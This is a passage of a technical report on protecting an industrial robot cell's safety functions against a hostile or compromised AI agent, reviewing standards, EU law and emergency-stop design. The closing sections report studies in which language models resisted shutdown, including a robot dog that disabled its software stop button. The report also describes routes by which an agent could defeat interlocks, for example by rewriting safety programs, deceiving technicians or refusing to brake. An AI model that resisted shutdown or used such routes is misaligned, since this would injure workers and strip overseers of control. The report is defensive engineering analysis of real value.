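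Using different products helps only if the agent cannot reach both. Two safety controllers from different manufacturers may share few design faults, but if engineers program both from the same workstation, an agent that controls that workstation could change both. For a pressurised tank, Lundteigen recommends a mechanical relief valve in place of a second electronic function. In the example cell, a mechanical stop on the arm would do a similar job.

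The shared cause can also extend beyond a single machine. Walkington and Sugavanam (2019), who work for ABB, a maker of safety controllers, point out in *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* that an attack can affect many systems at once, including emergency equipment such as fire-water pumps. They suggest that a plant may therefore need stronger security than the SIL of any one function would imply.

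### The dispute over attack probabilities

The 1% chance of a rewrite was an assumption, and engineers disagree about whether such a number can be meaningful. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) includes attacks in the calculation that sets the SIL. Engineers normally multiply the failure probabilities of the ordinary controller and the safety controller, which assumes that the failures are independent. The paper shows that this assumption is invalid when a data link connects the two, because an attacker who has taken over the ordinary controller may be able to use the link to reach the safety controller.

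Let a be the probability that a direct attack on the safety controller succeeds, b the probability that an attacker takes over the ordinary controller, and c the probability of getting from there to the safety controller. The probability that the safety controller falls is then

a + bc − abc

Assuming a hostile controller means setting b to 1, which leaves a + c − ac. If a is 0.1% and c is 1%, the result is about 1.1%, mostly from the link. Without the link, only the 0.1% remains. The calculation can show whether a plant would gain more from better hardware or better separation. Leaving attacks out of the calculation amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

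Tantawy and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities with attack trees, which map the routes to a target and give a likelihood for each step. Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the owner's permission, would help supply the numbers.

*The Notion of Security Risk* objects that these likelihoods depend mainly on people, who can change while the equipment stays the same. Whether someone uses an exploit may depend on a private quarrel that day, and no engineering method can estimate that. The chapter therefore ranks a weakness by how few obstacles to an attack remain. At the lowest level, nobody knows of the weakness. At the next levels, someone knows of it, then has an exploit, then has a way to get the exploit into the system. At the highest level, the exploit is already in place. The analyst combines this level, instead of a probability, with the severity of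 the possible harm. Walkington and Sugavanam likewise treat security risk as a qualitative judgement, because there is little historical data and threats change too fast for it to predict much.

AI agents strengthen both positions. Testers can run an agent against the same network many times and count its successes, which they could rarely do with skilled human attackers. That makes a and c easier to measure, at least for a particular agent and plant. But the results go out of date quickly, as AISI's tests of successive models have shown. A safety function may stay in service for 20 years, and nobody can measure in advance how well agents will attack it in its later years.

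The objection is convincing for certificates. A yearly attack probability listed next to a PFD would look equally reliable, even though it is a guess about people and future software, while the PFD comes from failure data. The formula is still useful for comparing designs, because cutting the link to the safety controller removes c, whatever its value was.

An assessor can also calculate how rare a rewrite would have to be for hardware failure to remain the larger risk. For the single-channel speed monitor facing a persistent agent, rewrites would have to happen less than 1.75 × 10⁻³ times a year, or less than about once in 570 years. No plant has the records to show this, and the few known attacks on safety controllers, such as TRITON, are not enough to establish a yearly rate. Checking whether the agent has any way to make the rewrite is more practical.

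## Checking what standards and law require against deliberate interference

A machine's certificates may already show an assessor that no attacker can rewrite its safety program, depending on which standards the manufacturer followed and when it sold the machine. Older safety standards cover faults and human error, and newer rules also cover people who break in. A software agent that already has a login does not fit well into any of these categories.

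### Where the safety standards assume honest software

IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL scale, is the weakest on this point. Ladkin's book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* examines the security clauses in the 2010 edition. When engineers analyse hazards, they must consider "malevolent or unauthorised action" along with faults and foreseeable misuse. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" analyse the threats, and if they find any, they "should" analyse the vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. Standards use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, so a manufacturer has to consider attacks but doesn't have to take any particular measure against them.

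Part 2 of the standard, on hardware, has no clause on security. Part 3, on software, requires a component's safety manual to describe any security measures "that may have been implemented", so a component with none can still comply. The rest of the standard assumes that the safety controller runs the program its engineers tested.

The third edition will change little about this. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the edition's binding security requirements stay within the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers to separate security standards for everything else. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition was still in development in mid-November. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of an earlier draft, which called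 it "essential" to take protective measures once an assessment had found a foreseeable cyber risk. IEC's later summary of the scope omits that sentence. The same draft did not cover precautions against "unauthorized persons" who might damage a safety system, but that phrase does not describe the plant's own agent, which is not a person and may well have authorisation.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, is stricter. A plant must assess the security risks to its safety systems, covering deliberate attacks, human error, the possible consequences and their likelihood. The design must provide "the necessary resilience" against the risks found. Access protection must cover the engineering functions that change the safety program, set bypasses or disable alarms. Staff may enable write access only through a documented procedure with safeguards such as authentication.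 They may not force a signal (override it with a fixed value) while the safety system is in service, unless procedures and access security support this.

These rules cover what an agent on an engineering workstation would need to do to disable a safety function. But the plant's owner decides who gets access and could give it to an agent. Part 2 of IEC 61511 gives a worked example of a plant with stronger barriers. That plant keeps the safety system physically separate from the ordinary controls, builds it with a different technology that needs its own maintenance interface, and connects neither system to the internet. All of this is guidance, and the standard does not apply to the example cell because the cell is machinery.

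### Security guidance for machines and robots

Machine builders can use IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), technical specification IEC TS 63074. It focuses on "intentional malicious actions" against safety-related control systems, and its topics include remote access, portable devices and multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication could stop an agent that has found an engineer's password but cannot press the button on the engineer's security key.

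The specification excludes deliberate changes to wiring or components and physical bypasses. This makes sense for a remote attacker, but an agent could persuade a technician to bridge the gate switch. Because the security team would handle the deception and the safety team the bypass, each might leave the problem to the other.

Besides its new cybersecurity requirements, ISO's robot standard, ISO 10218, has an older requirement for a selector that staff can lock in each operating mode, such as automatic or manual at reduced speed. The lock can be a key, but the standard also accepts other ways of restricting access, such as codes. A key and a code work about equally well if the software isn't trying to take control. An agent that is trying to do so cannot turn a key but might find a code in a shared folder, so the assessor should check which one the example cell has.

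The IEC technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 together with the security standard IEC 62443. It uses the term "security environment" for an area where all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. If such an area exists, safety engineers can work inside it much as they did before, but an agent with an account on the engineering workstation is already inside it too.

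The report defines an "inside attack" as one by an entity that is authorised to use a system but uses it in a way that those who granted the authorisation did not approve. An entity need not be a person, so the definition fits a hostile agent well. However, a technical report is guidance and does not require anyone to defend against such an attack.

### Where an agent falls on the IEC 62443 scale

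IEC 62443 is the main family of security standards for industrial control systems. It defines security levels by the kind of attacker the equipment should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | casual or accidental violation | | | |
| 2 | simple | low | general | low |
| 3 | sophisticated | moderate | specific to industrial control | moderate |
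| 4 | sophisticated | extended | specific to industrial control | high |

Plant owners choose a target security level for each zone, a group of equipment with similar security needs, and suppliers state which level their products can support. Security levels are independent of SILs, although both scales run from 1 to 4, so a SIL 3 safety controller may support only security level 1.

A capable agent does not fit in any one row. Judging by Booz Allen's tests, its skills belong at level 3 or 4, but its costs look more like level 2, given how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range. Motivation is hard to apply to software, but the column is really about how long an attacker keeps trying, and an agent can keep working through the night after a bored intruder would have given up.

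The scale combines these factors because expert skills used to be scarce and expensive, so an attacker with little money or interest was unlikely to have them. Agents weaken that link, and an assessor who gave most weight to cost would choose level 2 and underestimate the attack. Level 3 is therefore a better minimum for any safety system that an agent can reach over a network, and level 4 is better where an attacker could run many agents for weeks.

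This is a judgement rather than a measurement. Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords, and under IEC 62443, products should let owners change these even at level 1. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a plant neglects basic security, but not how an agent would fare against equipment that meets level 3.

The levels are also of limited use against an agent with authorized access. They mostly grade how hard it is to break into a system or exceed one's rights, and an agent with an engineer's account can load a new safety program without doing either. The parts of IEC 62443 that help against such an agent are the requirements that limit what each account may do, if the plant applies them.

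### The argument over separate security standards

Ladkin argues that the security clauses in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are not enough. He cites weaknesses that Chatham House, a British research institute, found at nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators charged phones from USB ports in the control room. Business networks were connected to control systems, and some internet connections were undocumented. Devices still had their factory passwords. In 1992, a maintenance contractor's infected computer passed malware into a plant's control system through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection meant to keep intruders out.

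According to Ladkin, the measures that the two standards require would not eliminate any of these weaknesses, though he leaves the detailed proof to the reader. The claim is easy to support for IEC 61508, which requires no specific security measure. It is harder to defend for IEC 61511, because a plant that found factory passwords in its security assessment would have to make its safety system resilient to them, even though the standard does not specify how. Ladkin also complains that IEC 61511 requires access control without guidance on who should have access. This complaint is more convincing, and it matters more now that a software agent can be one of the users.

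There are good reasons to put security in separate standards, as IEC does in the third edition of IEC 61508. IEC last revised IEC 61508 in 2010, and detailed rules on attacks from that year would now be badly out of date. Security also needs different specialists, and if safety and security standards both set rules for the same password, those rules could conflict.

Ladkin does not insist on a single document either. He calls for "supplementary measures" and points to detailed guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone has to apply the supplement. Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer can earn a SIL 3 certificate without meeting any level of IEC 62443. Separate standards would work if customers, certifiers or the law required both, and EU law will soon impose a similar requirement on new machines.

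### What changes in January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Annex III sets out the safety requirements for machines. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. "Corruption" here means tampering with software or data, or changing them by accident. The machine must also collect evidence of interference with its software, lawful or not. Section 1.2.1 covers the safety and reliability of control systems, including their resistance to foreseeable attacks by third parties.

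Manufacturers tried to delay these two sections. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes a request from several industry associations to postpone them until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, becomes mandatory. The associations put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each platform architecture. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) adds that security specialists are scarce and that two rounds of compliance work would be unmanageable. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the dangers of remote access were not new, and that companies that had been unwilling to prepare so far would not prepare if given more time.

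In April 2026, officials told the European Commission's machinery experts that they foresaw no delay to the new Machinery Regulation, according to the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, last updated on 21 October, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not move that date either. It took effect on 27 July and removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct rules on high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments, and none of them postpones section 1.1.9 or 1.2.1. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.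 Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to removing machinery from those AI Act rules because AI performs a growing number of safety-critical functions.

The agent in the example cell may not count as one of those functions. The Omnibus defines a safety component partly by its intended purpose, and a recital excludes AI intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. So whether a program-writing agent is covered could depend on how well the fence, gate interlock and safety controller protect people from its mistakes.

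Most machines now in factories will not have to meet the new requirements, because the Machinery Regulation does not apply retrospectively to machines already sold under the old directive. But an owner who makes a "substantial modification" takes on a manufacturer's duties, and a digital change can qualify. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and it must also make certain further protection necessary, such as guards that require changes to the existing safety controls. An owner who connects an agent to the example cell and decides that the existing protection is good enough will conclude that the change is not a substantial modification. If the owner is wrong about the protection, that legal conclusion is wrong too, and possibly nobody outside the company will ever check it.

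Manufacturers can certify their own safety controllers and light curtains sold from January only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they have to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed, and authorities presume that a product built to them meets the legal requirements they cover. The first list under the new law should appear before the end of 2026, and IBF Solutions expects some older standards to carry restrictions. The Commission has already given the example of a standard for rubber and plastics mills that might not count as evidence of meeting sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1.

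### EN 50742 and the example cell

The standard EN 50742, on protection against corruption, is meant to fill this gap. The European standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026, and on 5 October it was in its final vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The public draft of December 2025, *Safety of machinery* (2026) by CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, shows how the standard would work, but CENELEC has since revised the draft in response to comments.

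Under the draft, designers first identify a machine's hazards in the usual way and then assess the threats to its protective measures. They must not give a threat less weight because an attack seems unlikely, since nobody can predict whether someone will try. But they consider how likely an attempt is to succeed, based on the attacker's capability, the time available and the machine's exposure. They then choose a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3 for each safety function.

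SRSL 0 is for completely isolated safety systems and adds no specific requirements. It would be easy to claim wrongly, because the draft counts any link that can exchange information as a connection, including a single wire, a card reader and equipment brought in temporarily for maintenance. The example cell's safety controller would not qualify, because engineers program it from a workstation on the plant network.

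At SRSL 1, users must be authenticated and authorised before they can change safety software or settings, and the machine checks at startup that these are intact. A simple checksum, a number calculated from the program, is enough for that check. It detects accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace both the program and the stored checksum can defeat it. SRSL 2 adds regular checks during operation and, at installation, verification that the software comes from a legitimate source. SRSL 3, which designers might choose if the cell's network is connected to the internet, requires a unique identity for each user, specific privileges and cryptographic checks.

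The draft applies these rules to software processes as well as people, so an agent would need its own identity at SRSL 3. This would be a real obstacle to an intruder. But if the plant has authorised the agent to install safety programs, the agent would pass every check, and the controller would accept its program as genuine even if it lacked the gate interlock.

The machine must keep evidence of the change for at least five years and protect it against tampering. But the record need only include the type of intervention, a timestamp or other means of relating events to one another, and any deletion of the log. It need not identify who made the change or include a copy of the altered program. An investigator might learn that the gate logic changed on a certain night, but not whether the agent or an engineer changed it.

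Manufacturers that already use IEC 62443 can follow selected requirements from it instead of the SRSL scheme. For safety functions, the draft mostly sets security level 2, which is meant for attackers with general skills and low motivation. It sets only level 1 for network separation, which allows separation through software settings, and physical separation starts at level 2. The list for complete machines includes the IEC 62443 requirement to identify human users but not the one to identify software processes, although the list for components includes both. The list for complete machines also omits the requirement that covers changing default passwords. A manufacturer could therefore follow this route correctly and still sell a machine with weak defences against a capable agent.

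CENELEC's draft also states that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards" and can only undermine the protection against existing ones. Ladkin, by contrast, writes that an intrusion can cause a hazard, make one more frequent or disable a safety function. An intruder who lets too much material into a reactor, for instance, can raise the temperature to a dangerous level. The two views are compatible if the designer has already listed overheating as a hazard. But the draft sets an SRSL only for safety functions the designer has identified. If the designer of the example cell trusted the robot controller never to open the gripper in mid-swing and gave that hazard no safety function, the gripper would have no SRSL either.

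The draft does not cover the role of the machine's user or any external system connected to the machine. If a weakness remains after the designer has done what is possible, the instructions must tell the user how to compensate for it. The plant may then be relying on a warning in the manual, such as not to connect the machine to an untrusted network.

### Whether the law covers the machine's own agent

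Section 1.2.1's reference to "third parties" clearly covers a criminal who breaks into a plant or tricks its agent. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that the plant itself installed and authorised, because in ordinary legal language a third party is someone outside a relationship, and software is not a legal person. Even an agent that breaks in from elsewhere is a difficult case if no human intended the attack, as in the Hugging Face incident.

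Other definitions in the European Union's Machinery Regulation also refer to people. An operator is a "person or persons" who install, run, adjust or maintain a machine, so an agent that does this work is not an operator. Foreseeable misuse means use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers must consider how a machine with self-evolving behaviour may change, but only if the change is an "intended evolution" that they could foresee when they sold it. This does not cover an agent acting against its operators, because nobody intends that.

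Section 1.1.9 is a stronger argument for including the agent. Its main requirement is that connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation, whoever controls the device and whatever their motive. An agent usually runs on a computer connected to the machine, or on a remote server that communicates with the machine. If the agent's commands could defeat the gate interlock, the connection has led to a hazardous situation, whether or not the agent is a third party.

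This reading has limits. The manufacturer's duties generally apply under conditions it foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations, and it may not have foreseen an agent that the customer added years later. CENELEC's draft also defines corruption as "accidental or illegitimate" modification, which leaves unclear whether a change is illegitimate if the agent had permission to edit the program but not to remove the interlock. The definition of an inside attack in IEC TR 63069 would settle this, because it depends on what those who gave the permission approved, but the draft does not contain that definition.

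No court has ruled on these sections because they do not yet apply. The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the new law. An assessor should treat section 1.1.9 as covering the plant's own agent and should not rely on the words about third parties.

The regulation requires the control system of autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless trucks in a warehouse, to perform the safety functions by itself, even when someone gives orders through the remote supervisory function. That function may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and state, and only while the protective devices are working. These requirements do not apply to a fixed robot, but they would suit the example cell, and an owner could write them into the robot's purchase contract.

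### What each text demands and leaves open

| Text | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508:2010 | Hazard analysis must consider foreseeable malicious action; threat analysis is a recommendation | Any specific security measure |
| IEC 61508, third edition (vote closed November 2026) | Security requirements within the hazard and risk analysis | All other security, left to separate standards |
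| IEC 61511:2016 | Security risk assessment, a resilient design and protected engineering access | Who may have access; machinery is outside its scope |
| IEC TS 63074:2023 | Attention to deliberate attacks on machine safety controls | Physical bypasses, including those an agent asks a technician to fit |
| IEC TR 63069:2019 | Nothing binding; guidance on combining safety and security | Whether anyone must defend against the inside attacks it defines |
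| ISO 10218:2025 | Cybersecurity as far as it affects robot safety | Whether a key or an access code protects the operating mode |
| IEC 62443 | Protection graded by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation | How to rate an attacker with expert skills and low costs; harmful use of permissions already granted |
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Connections that cause no hazardous situation, resistance to malicious third parties, and evidence of software changes | Most existing machines; the status of the plant's own agent |
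| EN 50742, draft of December 2025 | A threat assessment, a security level for each safety function and five years of records | The user's role, external systems, older machines and who made a recorded change |

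## Tracing the emergency stop from the button to the motor

Unlike standards and certificates, a machine's circuit diagram shows which parts of its stop depend on software. The emergency stop is a good place to start reading the diagram because its circuit runs from the button a person presses to the motor. In the example cell, the gate switch and the light curtain also act through the last stages of this circuit.

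### From the button to the drive

The button beside the gate has two electrical contacts, each in its own loop of wire. While the machine runs, both contacts are closed and a small current flows through each loop. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, and a latch holds the button down. The safety controller stops the machine if either loop loses current, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button.

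The second loop is a backup in case the first fails, for instance because a crushed cable lets current flow past an open contact. If only one loop loses current, the safety controller stops the machine anyway and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. Many smaller machines do this with a safety relay, a device with fixed logic and usually no program for an agent to change.

Traditionally, the motors' power is cut by two contactors placed one after the other in the supply line, so that opening either is enough. An extra contact on each lets the safety controller check whether it opened. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a 2019 report by Werner, Zilligen and colleagues at the German accident insurers' research institute, notes that a drive that has lost its mains supply must recharge before the motor can move again, and that in older drives the rush of current can wear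 out the contacts.

Many newer machines use safe torque off instead. *Safety concept*, by the drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, describes the whole chain. The emergency stop button triggers a safety controller or safety relay, which switches off a two-channel 24-volt signal to the drive. Without that signal the drive cannot produce torque, although it still has mains power.

### Why commands cannot bring the torque back

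A drive turns mains electricity into direct current, and six transistors switch this current through the motor's three windings. The drive's processor calculates the pattern of pulses that turns the transistors on and off. In many drives, the pulses pass through optocouplers, which transmit signals as light, so that the processor has no electrical connection to the high-voltage side.

Safe torque off can work by cutting power to the optocouplers. Werner and colleagues explain that the processor may keep producing correct pulses, but none of them reaches the transistors. A compromised robot controller could not move the arm again without the 24-volt signal, which only the safety controller can restore. The agent must therefore be unable to change the safety controller's program.

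The design of the second channel varies between drives. Current flows through the motor only when a transistor in the upper group of three and one in the lower group conduct together, so a designer can give each group its own shut-off. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* describes such a drive, in which losing power at either of two inputs prevents motion.

Other drives block the pulses in one channel and use the second to signal the processor to stop generating them. For random faults, these are two independent ways to stop, but an agent that could replace the drive's internal software would defeat the second and leave only the first. Werner and colleagues rate a stop that relies on the processor alone at PL b at most. The assessor should ask the manufacturer whether either channel runs through the processor and who can update its software.

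The ordinary controller may also help find faults. Some drives cannot check their own shut-off channels, and Werner and colleagues accept the machine's existing PLC as one way to check them, using feedback signals from the drive. If an agent controlled the PLC, it could leave a failed channel unreported. The stop would still work through the other channel, but nobody would know that it had no backup. In a cell with an agent, this check belongs in the safety controller.

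Safe torque off has one small gap, though no command can exploit it. If two particular transistor faults occur at the same moment, the motor can jerk by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs (the pairs of magnetic poles on its rotor). With four pole pairs and a gear ratio of 100 to 1, the joint would turn less than half a degree, moving the end of a one-metre arm about 8 millimetres. Such a jerk hardly matters in the example cell, but it could injure someone changing a milling cutter by hand.

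### Brakes and the reset

Removing torque does not slow the arm down. Schneider Electric warns users of its drives that the motor coasts without braking after safe torque off, and that a holding brake takes time to engage. Robots usually have brakes that an electric current holds open and springs close when the current stops. The safety controller must be able to cut this current itself. If only the robot controller can cut it, a hostile one could hold the brakes open while the arm coasts or gravity pulls it down.

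Stopping a moving load is also much harder on a brake than holding a stationary one. Werner and colleagues cite test rules for emergency brakes on linear axes that require 1,000,000 operations under a static load but only 2,000 under a moving one. A hostile controller could use up those 2,000 operations by repeatedly triggering full-speed stops, much as it could wear out a contactor, but only if someone reset the machine after each stop.

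Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Under the rules that Werner and colleagues describe, a person can release the button only at the place where it was pressed, so that they can check the danger zone from there. In the example cell, a technician then presses a separate reset button wired to the safety controller. The controller accepts the reset only when the reset button comes back up, because otherwise a jammed or taped-down button would reset the cell automatically.

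Normally the arm then waits for a start command, but that command usually comes from ordinary software, so a hostile controller can move the arm as soon as the safety controller allows torque again. Everyone must therefore be outside the fence before the reset, and after a suspected takeover nobody should reset the cell until engineers have checked the robot controller. Anyone who has to work inside for long is better protected by a main switch locked off with their own padlock. Switching off the main power also removes the dangerous voltage that safe torque off leaves in the drive.

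### Where the ordinary controller still takes part

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and the US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three. The categories differ in when the motors lose power, which affects how much a hostile controller can still do.

| Stop category | What happens | What a hostile controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Nothing through the motors |
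| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the motors lose power | Refuse to brake, or even accelerate, until the power goes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the motors keep their power | Refuse to brake, or move again later, unless a safety function intervenes |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always cuts the power eventually. Category 0 has an apparent advantage against a hostile controller, but it gives up the motors' own braking. According to *Safe stop 1*, by the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz, an uncontrolled run-down often takes considerably longer than controlled braking. For a heavy machine without strong mechanical brakes, category 1 may be much safer, as long as the controller carries out the stop command.

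The simplest category 1 stop uses a timer. When someone presses the button, the safety controller or the drive's safety circuit signals the ordinary controls to brake and starts the timer. When the time is up, it removes the torque whether or not the arm has stopped. An agent that has seized the ordinary controls can ignore the signal but cannot extend the time, provided the timer runs in the protective path and the agent cannot change its setting.

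Until the timer runs out, nothing checks that the machine is slowing down. Werner and colleagues warn that in the worst case the motor could even accelerate. They are considering a fault, which a designer may reasonably judge too rare to matter. If the controller is hostile, however, the assessor has to assume that the motor will accelerate.

The alternative is to monitor the braking. The drive's safety circuit compares the motor's speed with a falling limit and removes the torque as soon as the speed exceeds it. Werner and colleagues consider this essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tons and could break loose if a defective drive accelerated them instead of braking. If a hostile controller does not brake, however, monitoring can only cut the torque early, after which the machine coasts or depends on its mechanical brakes.

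RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* describes a robot that uses both categories. A safety function triggers a category 1 stop, but an error in the safety system itself triggers a category 0 stop. On other robots, the owner chooses the category. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, refers readers to the controller's system parameters for changing it. Anyone assessing such a robot should find out whether an agent with access to the controller could also edit this setting. A switch from category 0 to category 1 would look like an ordinary adjustment, but would give a hostile agent extra time with the motors on.

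Category 2 relies the most on the ordinary controls. It suits work such as measuring a part in a machine tool, where the axes must hold their position exactly. Siemens' *Safety functions integral to the SINAMICS drives* describes a standstill monitor that works with the motor powered. The higher-level controller must bring the axes to rest within a set time and hold them there. If they then move too far, the safety function cuts the torque, so the safety of a person with a hand near the tool depends on how much movement the monitor allows and how quickly it reacts.

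### How far the arm travels

Suppose that the robot's gripper is moving at 2 metres per second when a worker outside the fence sees that something is wrong. The worker needs one second to react and press the button, during which the gripper travels 2 metres. If it then brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.4 seconds, its average speed while braking is 1 metre per second, which adds 0.4 metres:

2 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4 metres

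This leaves out the few hundredths of a second that the safety controller and the drive need to respond. Even so, the gripper covers more than four fifths of the distance before anyone presses the button. A light curtain that triggered the same stop within a tenth of a second would reduce the total to 0.6 metres.

The 0.4 metres also depends on something braking the arm. Suppose the cell uses a category 1 stop with a half-second timer, and the mechanical brakes slow the arm as quickly as the motors would, at 5 metres per second squared. During the half-second, a hostile controller could hold the arm at its present speed or accelerate it, in this example also at 5 metres per second squared. In the last row, a monitor detects that the motors are not braking the arm and removes the torque after 0.05 seconds.

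| Behaviour after the button press | Travel after the press | Total with one second to react |
|---|---|---|
| The arm brakes immediately | 0.4 m | 2.4 m |
| The controller holds the speed until the timer runs out | 1.4 m | 3.4 m |
| The controller accelerates until the timer runs out | 3.65 m | 5.65 m |
| The controller accelerates, but a monitor cuts the torque | 0.6 m | 2.6 m |

In the third row, the gripper reaches 4.5 metres per second and has about five times its original kinetic energy. An arm in a cell cannot travel 5.65 metres in a straight line, but it can sweep round and hit anything within its reach.

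The same delay affects automatic stops. Designers place a light curtain far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before a hand reaches it, and they measure the stopping distance with a controller that brakes on command. If the light curtain in the example cell triggered this timed stop, the arm could travel 3.25 metres further than the designer had measured. The assessor should therefore ask for a stopping test in which the controller does not brake on command, or for a monitor that makes a safe stop possible without the controller's braking.

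### A button that only software reads

A red button can look like an emergency stop without any of this circuitry behind it. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room, using the dog's camera. The room contained a big red button labelled as the dog's shutdown. The button worked only through software, which the model could alter.

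After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the physical robot could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so it may have behaved no differently from the simulated one.

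Researchers disagree about why a model would do this. Palisade had earlier run a software-only version, in which models solving maths problems learned that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports on a similar setup and argues that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs when told in advance to allow a shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in every run, even if it expected to be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when given the clearer instructions. In a small replication published on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, clearer instructions also reduced o4-mini's resistance from about 15% to zero in 100 runs.

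Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that after the instructions were clarified, most of the interference came from one model, Grok 4, and that even its rate fell to 2% under the strongest wording. He also objects that the study used only one task, in which nobody could be significantly harmed.

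DeepMind's explanation fits the maths experiment well, and Thorstad is right that we can learn little from these results about how an AI system would behave in a catastrophe. But neither point makes the robot dog's button safer. DeepMind did not test the robot, does not claim that its clearer instructions would work in other settings, and calls the behaviour evidence of a risk of accidents. If the stop depends on software that the model can change, the model can disable it whether it has misunderstood its task or is acting to preserve itself. The button in the example cell cuts the torque in either case, so its designer doesn't need to settle the dispute.

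An assessor can usually use the wiring to tell the two kinds of button apart. If a button is wired to an ordinary input of the robot controller or PLC, or is drawn on a touchscreen, it only sends a request to software. Such a button may still be useful for everyday stops, but it should not be red and yellow like an emergency stop, because a frightened person would then reach for it first.

### Who presses it, and what it stops

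On an unattended night shift, nobody is there to press the button, however well it is wired, though the fence and the gate interlock still work. When people are present, they may not recognise the danger. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers, warns that people cannot judge the hazards of robot production by observation alone. Robots pause in waiting positions, start unexpectedly, and change speed and direction unpredictably. A hostile controller could keep the arm still until someone came close, and this would look like a normal pause to that person. The one-second reaction time in the example is therefore optimistic.

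The button may also stop less than people expect. The button by the gate has to stop the robot, but the conveyor that brings the castings and the spindle of the machine tool may have their own emergency stop circuits and keep running. The simplest check is to run everything with nobody in the danger zones, press each button in turn and write down what keeps moving. Where one machine can push material or parts into another's danger zone, a single button should normally stop both.

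Some buttons send a message instead of opening a circuit. *Robot stopping functions*, from an ABB safety manual, lists dedicated safety inputs and safety protocols as ways to trigger a stop. A safety protocol is a set of rules for sending safety messages over a network that may also carry ordinary data. Typically, the sender numbers each message and adds a check value, and the receiver stops the machine if a valid message does not arrive in time. An agent that blocks the network therefore stops the machine. Forged messages are a greater concern, because many of these checks are designed to catch accidental errors, and an attacker who knows the rules could calculate a valid check value. The assessor of a networked button has to examine the security of the network and of the devices at both ends, which is unnecessary for a button on two loops of wire.

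Wireless buttons on handheld control panels have the same problem, and a few of their own. Interference or a flat battery can stop the machine when there is no emergency. Someone in a hurry can also pick up the next cell's panel and stop the wrong robot.

### When stopping is the attack

Anything that can stop a machine can also disrupt production. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) gives the example of a rival company attacking a software emergency stop and halting a manufacturer's entire process. A wired button limits this risk because someone has to press it in person, but it does not protect a robot whose language model can also trigger a stop.

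Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested this weakness in simulation. Their home robot received speech from its surroundings as text, with no reliable way to check who had spoken or whether a warning was true. An attacker could therefore halt it with false safety alerts, without tricking the model into breaking its rules. With the most effective alerts and no defence, the robot stopped in 68% of trials on average across four models.

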